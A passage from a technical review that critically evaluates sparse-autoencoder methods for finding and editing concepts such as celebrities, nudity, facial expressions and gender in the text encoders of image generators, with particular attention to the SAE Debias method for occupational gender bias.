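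The edit was less selective for nudity than for celebrities. On the same kind of user prompts that Kim and Ghadiyaram used, a detector found 18 exposed body parts in the edited generator's images, compared with 743 in the unmodified generator's. But the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.02 to 30.42, whereas targeting celebrities had not changed it. The gate probably opened for some harmless captions about people. Male genitalia were the only category of body part that did not become rarer, with 7 detections before the edit and 10 after. Such small counts could be detector errors, but they are a reason to check that a concept defined by words without a gender ("nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual") covers men and women equally.

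Tian and colleagues introduced the second step because concepts overlap. In their example, "nudity" and "person" both contain information about the human body, so switching off all the features of "nudity" could damage pictures of clothed people. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) reports the same overlap in video generators, where many features that a target concept activates also support other content. If so, a concept is a combination of features, and only some of them may be unique to it.

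Discarding the features that a concept shares with preserved concepts causes a problem for gender. Suppose the three strongest features for "woman" are "person", "female" and "adult", and those for "nurse" are "medical", "uniform" and "female". If "nurse" is on the list of concepts to preserve, the rule discards "female" from the set for "woman". If another preserved concept contains "person", the rule discards that too, leaving only "adult". The more strongly the encoder associates nurses with women, the more likely the rule is to discard the "female" feature that links them.

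The size of the edit also limits what we can infer about where a concept is stored. Multiplying the selected features by 0 would remove them. Tian and colleagues tried factors from −8 to 0 and found −2 sufficient for celebrities and artists' styles and −4 for nudity. At −2, a feature value of 5 becomes −10. The reversed features can cancel information about the concept in other features, so the concept can vanish from the image even if the selected features held only a third of it.

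The edits sometimes changed more than the target concept. When Tian and colleagues erased Adam Driver at blocks 6 to 10 of CLIP, the prompt "An oil painting of Adam Driver" still produced an oil painting of a person, as intended. But when they erased artists' styles at the same blocks, the generator produced photographs of people, although the original images contained none. Perhaps an artist's name is still encoded as a person's name after its style features are removed.

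### Comparing prompts that differ in one attribute

Kamenetsky and colleagues find features by contrasting a source prompt, such as "a woman", with a target prompt that adds one attribute, such as "a woman laughing".

1. Encode every token of both prompts with the SAE.
2. For each feature *i*, take its highest value over the tokens of each prompt. Call these *sᵢ* for the source and *tᵢ* for the target. This step is known as max-pooling, and it avoids having to guess which token holds the attribute.
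3. Compute the ratio *Rᵢ* = *tᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *ε*), where *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Divide all the ratios by the largest one and keep the features above a threshold *ρ*.
5. Build an edit direction that has the target's values for these features and zero for all others.

The features found from a single pair of prompts may include accidents of wording. Kamenetsky and colleagues therefore have a language model write 100 pairs for each attribute, such as "man eating cake" and "happy man eating cake", and compute a direction from each pair. They stack the 100 directions into a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find the direction that best summarises them.

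For example, suppose three pairs give the directions (5, 1, 0), (5, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 0), where the first number belongs to a "laughing" feature and the others to accidental features. The leading singular vector is about (0.996, 0.067, 0.067). Each accidental feature was 20% as strong as "laughing" in the pair where it appeared, but is only about 7% as strong in the singular vector. The output is therefore a weighted set of features, with the largest weights on those that appear consistently across pairs.

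To edit an image, Kamenetsky and colleagues add this direction to the code of one token, such as "woman", and decode the result. They keep the same starting noise and strengthen the edit as denoising proceeds, because the early steps determine the image's layout.

They tested the method on 63 images from FLUX with edits such as smiling, laughing, older and younger. In automatic measurements, it balanced making the change and preserving the rest of the image better than the rivals they tested. They also asked people to choose between the method's edits and those of rival methods that use FLUX. The table shows how often people chose the method's edits.

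| Rival method | Preserves the image | Follows the prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Kontext, an image editor, with varied guidance strength | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| FLUX Kontext with milder or stronger instructions | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Concept Sliders, which trains an add-on for each attribute | 71% | 67% | 71% |
| FluxSpace, which edits inside the denoiser without training | 59% | 92% | 93% |

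Preserving the image is the criterion closest to selective control, but two of its four results, 59% and 60%, are weak. If the study's 390 responses were divided evenly among the four rivals, each percentage is based on about 98 responses, too few to distinguish these two results clearly from 50%.

The selectivity comes partly from the timing of the edit, not from the features alone. Without the gradual increase in strength, an "angry" edit based on many pairs slightly changed a woman's hair colour, necklace and dress texture, which all stayed the same when the increase was used.

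The clearest sign of entanglement is that a "beard" edit by Kamenetsky and colleagues turned an image of a woman into one of a man. They suggest that the SAE cannot fully separate concepts that the generator ties together. Alternatively, the edit direction may contain a "male" feature, since prompts about beards are usually about men. Inspecting the features in the direction and comparing the image with one from the plain prompt "a woman with a beard" would help to decide between these explanations.

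The benchmark could not have shown how common this problem is, because it applied "beard" and "bald" only to its nine prompts about men. Its twelve prompts about women received edits such as "smiling", "curly hair" and "old". The published examples for age look better. An edit could make one person in a scene older without changing the other. This shows that the edit stays with one person, but the scores do not record whether a person who looks older also looks more masculine or feminine. Kamenetsky and colleagues add that they could improve some complex edits by choosing features by hand, so the automatic rule does not always find the best set.

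The ratio in step 3 is biased towards features that are inactive on the source prompt, which is a problem for studying gender and occupation. Suppose *ε* is 0.01 and the prompts are "a nurse" and "a female nurse". If a "female" feature already has a value of 3 on "a nurse" and rises to 4, its ratio is 1.3. A feature for the exact phrase "female nurse" that rises from 0 to 1 has a ratio of 100. After division by the largest ratio, "female" scores 0.013 and would fall below most thresholds. For a mechanic, "female" might start at 0 and pass easily. The association between gender and occupation could thus cause the procedure to select different features for the same attribute in different occupations.

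### Steering first and naming afterwards

Olson and colleagues work in the opposite direction and are the only ones of the four teams to test features one at a time. For each of the roughly 10% of features that passed their part-of-speech filter, they add the feature's direction *dᵢ* to the token states:

*x*_steered = *x* + *λdᵢ*

They also apply the opposite shift to the negative text states, which the denoiser moves away from. They then show four sample images to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text, and ask it for keywords that distinguish the steered images from the originals. The most distinctive keyword becomes the feature's name.

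The feature names include "bird", "desert", "neon", "blonde hair", "elderly" and "creative expression". In example images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, steering with the "elderly" and "sunglasses" features produced elderly people and people wearing sunglasses.

Two steps of this procedure could hide a gender feature. The filter selects for nouns, adjectives and adverbs, so it may discard a feature that fires mainly on the pronouns "she" and "her". The naming step weights keywords by inverse document frequency, which favours words that few other features share. If many features turned men into women, "woman" would be a common keyword, and this step would name those features after something rarer, such as "blonde hair". Giving each feature one main name also leaves its side effects unrecorded.

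To check the names, Olson and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well images matched prompts with and without the added keyword. They averaged the results over 100 prompt-attribute pairs.

| | Original prompt | Prompt plus attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered image | 0.264 | not reported |
| Steered image | 0.216 | 0.228 |

The steered images matched the extended prompt better than the original one, and the difference of 0.012 is statistically significant. But the table doesn't report how well the unsteered images matched the extended prompt, so the difference can't be attributed to steering. An extra word can raise the similarity of any image, particularly if the prompt already suggests the attribute. If the unsteered images scored 0.276 with the extended prompt, they would gain just as much from the keyword, and steering would have contributed nothing. A score of 0.250 would support the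 feature names, because the keyword would then fit only the steered images.

Steering reduced the reported similarity to the original prompt by 0.048, four times the gain from adding the keyword. Some loss is expected when steering adds something the prompt did not mention, but a loss this large suggests that the features also changed or removed things the prompt asked for.

Many features in Stable Diffusion 3.5 had no clear meaning, and the model was also substantially harder to steer. Olson and colleagues attribute the steering difficulty to its three text encoders. Features found in one generator's CLIP encoder therefore may not have counterparts in a newer generator.

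### How many features a concept needs

Later methods give a more direct indication of whether one feature could be enough. Shivam and colleagues trained an SAE on CLIP's token states and compared prompts that name a celebrity with prompts that name other people. They score each feature by

*Sᵢ* = (*fᵢ* − *w·rᵢ*) / (spread of its values)

where *fᵢ* is the feature's average value on prompts about the target, *rᵢ* is its average on the other prompts, and *w* sets how heavily firing on other prompts counts against it. They keep the features with the highest scores. During generation, they measure how far each token's code points from the other people towards the target, and they remove that component.

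One experiment varied the number of features for a single target, Elon Musk. The score below is the change in the target minus the change in other people and generic prompts.

| Features kept | Score with *w* = 0.1 | Score with *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.360 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.366 |
| 48 | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| 200 | 0.328 | 0.293 |

Even with the more favourable ranking, ten features had almost no effect and twenty were enough. The low weight probably requires more features because it ranks the wrong ones first. For example, a feature that fires equally on all portraits, with *fᵢ* = *rᵢ* = 5, carries no information about who is in the portrait, yet its numerator is 4.5 when *w* = 0.1, compared with 0 when *w* = 1.

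These figures show that editing only the few top-ranked features can fail where editing a few dozen succeeds, and that the number required depends on the ranking rule. They come from one celebrity, one SAE and one editing method, so they do not establish the minimum number of features needed to edit gender. Gender may need fewer features than a person's identity, because identity combines a face, a profession and much else.

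The same set of features also responded to indirect descriptions. "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal that Musk's name produced, while the signal for Bill Gates stayed low. Similarly, a neutral prompt about a nurse can imply a gender without stating it. A detector that responds to implied concepts is useful for studying such associations, but one cannot tell from its response whether the prompt stated the concept or the encoder inferred it.

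Shivam and colleagues also ran the same edit directly on the token states, without the SAE. Removal was slightly stronger (a target change of 0.399, compared with 0.387 with the SAE) but less selective, as it preserved the faces of similar people less well (a similarity of 0.722, compared with 0.848).

Baker uses a linear probe to decide how many features to match to a concept. He ranks features by how much more they fire on that concept than on others, then finds the smallest set that lets a probe recognise the concept almost as accurately as it would with all the features. He tests the selected features by using them to remove and insert 20 kinds of object. The features come from the U-Net of SDXL-Turbo, so this is indirect evidence about text encoders.

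With tuned strengths, the older method SAeUron removed the target object from 93.7% of images, and Baker's method removed it from 82.7%. At the same strengths, Baker's method did better at insertion. Baker measured insertion as a ratio, dividing the change in an image classifier's score for the new object by the average change for the 19 other objects. The ratio was 2.64 for his method and 2.48 for SAeUron. Even with his method, the scores for the other objects changed on average 38% as much as the score for the new one.

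Removing a feature can look more selective than inserting one because removal multiplies the feature's value, which has no effect where the feature is inactive. Insertion adds the feature's direction whether or not the feature was active. Turning a typical image of a male mechanic into one of a woman probably requires insertion, so results on erasing nudity or celebrities may overstate how selectively gender can be changed.

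*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) avoids the search for matching features by assigning each concept its own block of ten numbers in the autoencoder's code before training. It trains on about 1,500 prompts encoded by Stable Diffusion 3.5's T5 encoder, and a block can be nonzero only when the prompt contains its concept. Because the researchers choose where each concept goes in the code, a concept having its own block is not evidence that the text encoder keeps that concept separate.

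### Scores on the three tests

The table scores the four procedures on detection, concentration and selective control.

| Procedure | What it produces | Detection | Concentration | Selective control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Ghadiyaram | dense vector | not tested | not tested | mixed: ordinary images keep their quality, but neighbouring faces change |
| Tian and colleagues | set of features | good for whole prompts, through the gate | not tested | good with the gate, unknown without it |
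| Kamenetsky and colleagues | weighted set of features | not tested | not tested | fairly good for expressions, poor for a beard on a woman |
| Olson and colleagues | one feature | partial: words that activate it, without error rates | not tested | weak: a small gain and a larger loss in similarity |

Detection gets little attention because a procedure can steer well without it. Tian and colleagues come closest to testing it. Their gate recognises nearly all ordinary prompts as ordinary at a threshold that misses no target. However, the gate uses an error computed from the whole token state, so the result does not give precision or recall for a single feature. Olson and colleagues record which words activate each feature, so they have the data to test single features, but they use the words only as a filter.

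The largest gap is the lack of any test of concentration. Training a new probe after removing the selected features would fill this gap without generating any images. For gender, the test would need prompts that state the gender of people in many occupations, with equal numbers of men and women in each. Otherwise the probe could predict gender from occupation, and its accuracy would stay high even if the selected features had held all the direct information about gender.

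## Gender directions computed separately for each occupation

Of the five teams that have trained SAEs on the text encoders of image generators, only Wu and colleagues set out to change the gender shown for an occupation. Their method, SAE Debias, computes a gender direction for each occupation instead of searching for a gender feature. They use labelled biographies to find the difference between the average SAE codes for men and women in the occupation, then subtract a decoded version of this difference from the prompt's token states.

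### The biographies

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected the biographies for *Bias in Bios*, a study of gender bias in programs that guess people's occupations. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, so the label is binary. Wu and colleagues used 257,478 biographies, the same number as in the training set of LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, a public release slightly smaller than the original. In LabHC's release, 53.9% of the subjects are men.

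Professors, physicians and attorneys account for 48% of the biographies, while rappers account for only 0.35%, or about 900. In a small occupation, the average code for the less common gender is therefore computed from few texts. The 28 occupations include no manual trade such as plumbing or farming.

De-Arteaga and colleagues wanted a program to predict a person's occupation from a biography, so they removed the opening sentence, which states it. In their invented example, they remove "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse" but keep the sentences about her degree and experience. The public preview of the *bias in bios* data contains a text labelled "professor" that calls its subject an "adjunct instructor", and a text labelled "nurse" that still mentions nursing qualifications. So the SAE learns from many texts that imply an occupation without naming it.

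Men's and women's biographies within an occupation also differ in more than names and pronouns. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed the names and pronouns, their classifiers still recognised some occupations more reliably for one gender than for the other. A male-minus-female average includes all these differences.

### From biographies to an edit

Once the SAE has encoded the EOS state of every biography, the method works as follows.

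1. For each occupation *P*, average the codes of the men's biographies and the codes of the women's biographies, and subtract: *Δ_P* = *μ*_male − *μ*_female.
2. If the prompt names one of the 28 occupations, use its stored difference as *Δ*.
3. For any other occupation, encode the token state of the occupation word (the "job token") and compute its cosine similarity *sᵢ* with each stored difference *Δᵢ*. Then blend the 28 differences: *Δ* = Σ *wᵢΔᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*/*T*).
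4. Decode the result and add it to the state *x* of the job token: *x*_edited = *x* + *D*(*γΔ*), where *γ* is a small negative number.

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A lower temperature *T* makes the blend favour the closest matches more strongly. With only two stored differences, whose similarities were 0.3 and 0.1, the weights would be 88% and 12% at *T* = 0.1 but 55% and 45% at *T* = 1.

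Step 3 compares the job token with gender differences, not with the occupations' average codes. Wu and colleagues did this to match the bias-related part of the prompt and leave the profession alone. As a result, the gender direction for "plumber" can draw most heavily on an occupation that has little to do with plumbing.

Most of the evaluation depends on this borrowing. Wu and colleagues test 83 occupations that Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) compiled for *DALL-Eval*. Only ten of them are among the 28 in the biographies (accountant, architect, dentist, journalist, nurse, painter, photographer, professor, surgeon and teacher), so the other 73 need a blend.

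A test without an SAE suggests that a gender direction computed from a single occupation may not work well for others. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a gender vector computed from "mechanic" left 96% of carpenters male, and one computed from "childcare worker" left 85% of flight attendants the usual gender for that job. Averaging over ten varied occupations gave consistent results. This suggests that a blend of directions from many of the 28 occupations would work better than one that relies on the closest match.

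### What the decoded direction amounts to

Because decoding is only a multiplication by *D* plus a fixed bias *b*, the decoded average of many codes equals the average of the decoded codes. The decoded gender difference is therefore

*DΔ_P* = (*Dμ*_male + *b*) − (*Dμ*_female + *b*) = mean *x̂*_male − mean *x̂*_female

In this formula, *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of a biography's EOS state, and the bias cancels. If *e* = *x* − *x̂* is the reconstruction error, the same quantity is

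*DΔ_P* = (mean *x*_male − mean *x*_female) − (mean *e*_male − mean *e*_female)

The first bracket is the difference between the average token states of men and women, which doesn't require an SAE to compute. The second bracket is zero if the SAE makes the same average error for both genders. So when the reconstruction is good, SAE Debias adds almost the same vector as a method with no SAE. For the 73 unlisted occupations, it adds a weighted average of such vectors, and the SAE's main contribution is to set the weights.

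In the example with two toy dictionaries from the discussion of the SAE loss, a female nurse outdoors is (3, 4, 1) and a male nurse outdoors is (3, −4, 1), so the plain male-minus-female difference is (0, −8, 0).

| Dictionary | Change in the code from female to male nurse | Decoded difference |
|---|---|---|
| separate features | "female" −4, "male" +4 | (0, −8, 0) |
| mixed features | "female nurse" −5, unnamed feature +4.8, "male mechanic" +1.4, "outdoors" −1 | (0, −8, −1) |

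The decoded vectors are nearly identical, even though only one of the two dictionaries has features for gender. An edit with either vector would have nearly the same effect on the image, so a successful edit cannot show that the SAE has isolated gender in a few features.

The small discrepancy in the last row also shows that the approximation fails when reconstruction errors differ by gender. The mixed dictionary reconstructs the setting for the female nurse but not for the male nurse, so the edit would slightly change the setting. If an SAE missed part of the gender information itself, the direction would be too short along the missing component.

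The discrepancy can be larger if the stored averages come from codes without the TopK step. The first formula still holds, but overlapping features can make the decoded difference much longer than the plain difference or change its direction.

Averaging makes the code less sparse, even with TopK. In the SAE for Stable Diffusion 1.x, each biography activates at most 32 features, but different biographies activate different features. The roughly 900 texts about rappers produce up to 28,800 activations, spread over a dictionary of 24,576 features. A few entries of *Δ* may still dominate, but the results Wu and colleagues report do not depend on whether they do. They could test this by keeping only the 1, 10 or 100 largest entries, decoding those and repeating the evaluation. If ten entries had the same effect on the images as the full difference, that would be evidence that a small set of features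 can control gender.

### A possible problem with the sign

Because the difference *Δ* always runs from women to men and *γ* is always negative, the formula as printed shifts every occupation towards women. In the toy example, *γ* = −0.25 turns (0, −8, 0) into (0, 2, 0), which makes a nurse prompt more female. That shift is right for a mechanic prompt, but a nurse prompt needs the opposite one. Wu and colleagues describe no change of sign for occupations that the generator already draws mostly as women.

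An edit that pushed every occupation towards women could lower the average imbalance even if it carried no information about any particular occupation's stereotype. Cho and colleagues found that in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 63 of the 83 occupations leaned male and 20 leaned female. Eight of those 20, including receptionist and secretary, appeared as women in all nine images, so the edit could not make them more one-sided.

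Results for individual occupations would show whether this happened. The averages for prompts that specify a gender give conflicting hints. After the edit in SDXL, more images of "a man" came out as women than images of "a woman" came out as men, as expected from a push towards women. But in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edit almost eliminated this kind of error. The printed formula may not match the code that Wu and colleagues ran, or a direction computed from EOS states may act differently on the job token.

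### How skew and mismatch work

Wu and colleagues use the prompt "a photo of a person who works as a [occupation]" and two versions that replace "a person" with "a man" or "a woman". They generate ten images per prompt and ask BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, whether the person looks male or female. For the neutral prompts, they compute

Skew = average over occupations of max(*N*_male, *N*_female) / 10

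For the gendered prompts, the mismatch rate is the share of images whose apparent gender differs from the one in the prompt. The composite mismatch rate combines the overall rate *O* with the gap between the rates for men (*M*) and women (*F*):

Composite = √(*O*² + (*F* − *M*)²)

Jung, Jang and Wang (2024) introduced both measures in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*. They introduced the composite because the same overall rate of 3% can result from very different treatment of men and women. If the rate is 3% for both, the composite is also 3%, but if it is 0% for men and 6% for women, the composite is 6.7%.

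A generator that chose each figure's gender by a fair coin flip would have an expected skew of 62.3%, not 50%, because ten flips usually don't split evenly. The larger group would average 5 + 5 × 252/1,024 = 6.23 images, where 252 is the number of ways to get exactly five men and 1,024 is the number of possible sequences. This floor also makes skew insensitive to changes near balance. If an occupation's true share of men falls from 60% to 50%, its expected skew falls only from 64.7% to 62.3%.

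Skew also doesn't measure which gender is in the majority, so an occupation that flips from nine men and one woman to one man and nine women keeps a skew of 90%. The formula divides by ten regardless of how many images BLIP-2 could label, so an image without a recognisable person can lower the skew without making the remaining images more balanced.

BLIP-2 seems adequate for this comparison. Cho and colleagues found that it agreed with a human expert on 99.2% of images in which the expert could judge gender. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) reports that BLIP-2 labelled 98.8% of men correctly but only 88.3% of women, and that its overall bias scores were too high by the equivalent of 1.3 to 2.2 points of skew. But an error rate of 12% for women cannot apply to Wu and colleagues' gendered prompts, because BLIP-2 labelled fewer than 1% of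 the images for "a woman" as male. The neutral prompts may produce more figures whose gender is ambiguous, and an edit that blurs gender could add to them.

### The effect on four generators

Each skew value is computed from 830 images, ten for each of 83 occupations, so the percentages can be converted to image counts. The table's fourth column gives the drop in the number of images that show an occupation's more frequent gender. The fifth gives the drop in skew as a share of the gap between the original skew and the 62.3% floor.

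| Generator | Skew before | Skew after | Drop in images | Excess skew removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.18 | 83.49 | 14 | 7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 83.25 | 81.93 | 11 | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 83.01 | 82.53 | 4 | 2% |
| SDXL | 93.98 | 87.95 | 50 | 19% |

Most of the imbalance remained in every generator. The drop of 14 images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 amounts to one image for every six occupations.

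The three smallest changes could be due to chance. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they give no confidence interval for skew, but the spread of gender shares in Cho and colleagues' counts can be used to estimate its standard error roughly. With ten images per occupation, the standard error is about one point for a single skew value and about 1.4 points for the difference between two independent runs. The drops of 1.69, 1.32 and 0.48 points are close to or below 1.4 points, whereas SDXL's drop of 6.03 points is well above it. If the edited and unedited images started from the same noise, the comparison would be more precise, and some of the smaller changes could be real.

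The gendered prompts and the quality measures point in different directions for the older models and SDXL.

| Generator | Composite mismatch, before → after | Inception Score, before → after | CLIP score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1.74 → 0.14 | 16.10 → 15.72 | 21.13 → 21.13 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.94 → 0.66 | 14.93 → 14.93 | 21.12 → 21.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.60 → 1.01 | 14.69 → 14.70 | 21.12 → 21.12 |
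| SDXL | 0.00 → 1.81 | 13.79 → 10.25 | 21.03 → 21.15 |

The benefit is clearest in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Before the edit, 12 of the 830 images for "a man" looked female and 2 of the 830 for "a woman" looked male. Afterwards, one of the 1,660 images appeared to have the wrong gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the total fell only from seven to six. The figures for Stable Diffusion 2.1 are inconsistent, because the rates of 0.52% for men and 0.48% for women average to 0.50%, not to the reported overall rate of 0.60%.

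The edit reduced skew most in SDXL, but it also did the most damage there. SDXL had no mismatches before the edit and 16 afterwards, 14 of them for "a man". Its Inception Score fell by 26%. This score is high when an image classifier recognises a definite object in each image and finds many kinds of object across the set, so the edited images were less recognisable, less varied or both. Wu and colleagues describe the scores before and after the edit as comparable, which is true of the older generators but not of SDXL.

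The choice of baseline also matters, because two measurements of unedited SDXL differ by almost 11 points, which is more than the effect of the edit. Wu and colleagues measured a skew of 93.98. Jung and colleagues measured 83.25, using the same 83 occupations and prompt, ten images per occupation and the same question to BLIP-2. The difference probably comes from generation settings, such as the number of denoising steps or how strongly the prompt guides the image. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* supports the higher value. Its bias score for occupations in SDXL, based on hand-labelled images, corresponds to a skew of about 95%. The baselines for Stable Diffusion 1.4 agree better, as Cho and colleagues' measure of imbalance corresponds to a skew of about 86%, compared with Wu and colleagues' 85.18.

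### The authors' case

Wu and colleagues present SAE Debias mainly as a practical tool, and it has real advantages as one. The generator needs no retraining, and each text encoder needs only one SAE for all prompts. In the three older generators, the CLIP score did not change and the Inception Score barely changed. The average skew fell in all four generators, which would happen only one time in 16 if each change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall.

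The method also compares well with most of the others in Wu and colleagues' own tests. Jung and colleagues' SFID replaces the entries of a vector that best predict gender with neutral values, and CLIP-clip removes the entries that share the most information with gender. On the older generators, both had skews between 83.4 and 84.7, slightly worse than SAE Debias in every case. Prompt-Debias, which removes gender directions derived from fixed prompts, reached 76.57 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the lowest skew of any method. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' statement that SAE Debias achieved the best skew on all models. They correctly note, however, that Prompt-Debias often produced the wrong gender when the prompt specified one. Its composite mismatch on that generator was 17.84, compared with 1.01 for SAE Debias.

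Wu and colleagues offer attention maps as evidence of how the edit works. The maps, summed over the denoising steps, show which parts of the image draw on a given token. In examples for an assistant, an attorney, a plumber and a nurse, attention to "person" was concentrated on the face before the edit and spread over the body, clothing and surroundings afterwards. Wu and colleagues conclude that the generator relies less on facial features associated with gender after the edit.

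However, CLIP's causal mask prevents an edit to "nurse" from changing the state of "person", which comes earlier in the prompt. The attention map for "person" must therefore have changed inside the denoiser. Each image patch's attention weights sum to one across the tokens, so a change to "nurse" can shift the attention to every other token. The maps also change when the picture changes. A spread of attention would be better evidence of reduced gender bias if it appeared consistently in images where the person's apparent gender changed and did not appear after an edit unrelated to gender.

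### What the ablations reveal

Wu and colleagues tested two variants of their method that both help show how much the gender direction itself contributes. The first uses the prompt's EOS state instead of the job token to find the most similar occupations. The second replaces the difference between the male and female codes with their average.

| Generator | Unedited skew | Main method | EOS variant | Average of both genders |
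|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.18 | 83.49 | 83.73 | 84.94 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 83.25 | 81.93 | 86.14 | 81.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 83.01 | 82.53 | 83.49 | 82.77 |

The EOS variant left Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 more skewed than they were without any edit. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the EOS state representing the whole prompt, which makes it worse at capturing local bias. They say the variant uses the same weighting formula. If it also uses the same 28 stored differences, then only their blend has changed, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that change moved the skew by 4.2 points, three times as much as the main method lowered it. In that case, either the skew depends heavily on the weights or the results are noisier than they appear.

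The average direction is the more informative variant because it should contain little of the contrast between men and women. In the toy example with the separate dictionary, averaging the reconstructions of the male and female nurse gives (3, 0, 0), which is the "nurse" direction. Subtracting it makes the prompt less about a nurse but doesn't directly change gender. Yet on Stable Diffusion 1.5 the average direction gave a skew of 81.52, slightly better than the 81.93 of the gender difference, and on 2.1 it was only 0.24 points worse. The gender difference had its largest advantage on 1.4, where it did better by 1.45 points, about one standard error.

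If the average pools all biographies instead of giving men and women equal weight, it contains the stereotype as well as the occupation. With nine female nurses for every male nurse, the pooled average is (3, 3.2, 0). Subtracting it would make the nurse prompt less female, as intended, so the variant would be a sensible way to reduce bias and its success would be less surprising.

Wu and colleagues prefer the gender difference because the average direction produced more mismatches on gendered prompts in all three generators. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average direction produced 16 mismatched images overall (0.96%), compared with 10 (0.60%) for the gender difference. They suggest that averaging smooths away features specific to each gender, so the people in the images become harder to tell apart. The edits may also differ in size, since an occupation's average code is probably longer than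 the difference between its male and female versions. With the same *γ*, the average would then disturb the job token more. Matching the lengths of the two vectors would separate the effect of direction from that of size.

The row for the average direction on Stable Diffusion 1.5 may also be based on fewer images. Its mismatch rates of 1.05% and 0.15% don't correspond to whole numbers of images out of 830, but they match seven and one out of 664, or eight images per prompt. Eight fair coin flips give an expected skew of 63.7%, so if there were eight images per prompt, the comparison with 81.93 would slightly understate how well the average direction did.

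### What a random direction would add

The ablations do not rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the job token would lower the skew. If an edit weakens the encoding of "mechanic", the generator has less information about the occupation and may produce what it usually would for "a person who works". Images for some occupations could then become more gender-balanced, even though the edit had nothing to do with gender. This explanation is plausible for SDXL, where image quality fell.

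A control would test it by adding a random vector, scaled to the length of the decoded gender difference, to the job token. In 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with any fixed direction, so it would contain almost no gender information. If many such vectors reduced the skew of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by about 1.7 points, the published reduction would be no evidence of a gender direction. If they left the skew unchanged, the case for the gender difference would be much stronger.

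A random vector may be too weak a control, because it can point in directions that real token states never vary along and that don't affect the denoiser's output. A stricter control would shuffle the gender labels within each occupation and recompute the difference between the two groups. This difference would reflect ordinary variation between biographies, with no systematic gender contrast, and could be scaled up to the length of the gender direction.

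Reversing the sign of *γ* would be another check that takes little compute. A gender direction should produce more women with one sign and more men with the other, whereas a general disturbance would have similar effects with either sign. A comparison with the plain difference of average token states would also show whether the SAE improves on this simpler method, which it closely resembles.

### Training on one position and editing another

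Wu and colleagues take the gender differences from EOS states but apply them to the job token. The EOS state of a biography summarises a paragraph about one person, and the paragraph may never name that person's occupation. In an audit prompt, the state of "nurse" represents that word and the neutral words before it.

The mismatch affects the two kinds of occupation differently. For the ten listed occupations, Wu and colleagues use a stored difference and need only assume that gender has a similar direction in both positions. For the other 73, they must also encode the job token with an SAE that was never trained on word states. The pre-encoder bias *b* represents a typical EOS state, so every job token probably differs from it in much the same way. If this common difference dominates the codes, "plumber" and "receptionist" will have similar codes and receive nearly the same blend of gender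 directions.

A researcher could check the first assumption without generating any images. In "a man who works as a nurse" and "a woman who works as a nurse", the state of "nurse" can include information from the earlier gender word. Subtracting one state from the other gives a gender direction at the position being edited. A high cosine similarity between this direction and the stored difference for nurses would support the transfer from EOS states to word states, while a value near zero would undermine it.

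The local edit may also be too narrow to have much effect. Wu and colleagues edit only one of the 67 positions that can contain information about the occupation in the nurse prompt. In a generator that uses the next-to-last layer, the other 66 states reach the denoiser unchanged. If the last layer follows the edit, those states can pick up some of it through one round of attention, but they already contain what the earlier layers took from the unedited word. Experiments on Stable Diffusion suggest that the EOS state strongly influences the image, so the small reductions in skew could mean that the edit missed most of the gender information, even if its direction was right.

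Eighteen of the 83 occupations have more than one word, so "the job token" does not identify a single position in a title like "sign language interpreter". With a causal mask, only the last word's state can represent the whole title, and editing any one word leaves the others unchanged.

SDXL adds another unedited route, because Wu and colleagues edit only the larger of its two text encoders. Even at the job token, 768 of the 2,048 numbers (37.5%) come unchanged from the smaller encoder, which can still supply its own association between occupation and gender. Surprisingly, SDXL still showed the largest fall in skew. It started with the most imbalance to remove, but the fall in its Inception Score suggests that the edit was also stronger. Repeating the SDXL test at several values of *γ* would show whether skew can fall before the images deteriorate, and editing both encoders would show how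 much of the remaining imbalance comes from the smaller one.

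## Single features that respond to one gender

The gender direction that Wu and colleagues add to a prompt can draw on thousands of features at once. By contrast, An, Jang and colleagues report in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) that an SAE trained on CLIP learns single features for "female" and "male", which they call social neurons. They also report that switching these features off makes CLIP less biased.

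They train separate SAEs on the last layers of CLIP's text and image encoders. For the text encoder, they try training on 12,454 photograph captions from a dataset called Cocogender and on the *Bias in Bios* biographies. The main results use the captions, 65% of which describe men. At most 20 features are active at a time. The dictionary has eight times as many features as the input vector has dimensions, which gives 4,096 features for the smaller CLIP version they test (ViT-B/16) and 6,144 for the larger one (ViT-L/14@336).

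### The selection rule

The SAE trains without gender labels, but choosing the features requires them. An and colleagues select the female feature as follows.

1. Encode all captions about women, and count how many of them each feature fires on, meaning that its value is not zero.
2. Keep the features that fire on at least 90% of these captions.
3. Make the same kind of list from the captions about men.
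4. Remove from the women's list every feature that is also on the men's list.
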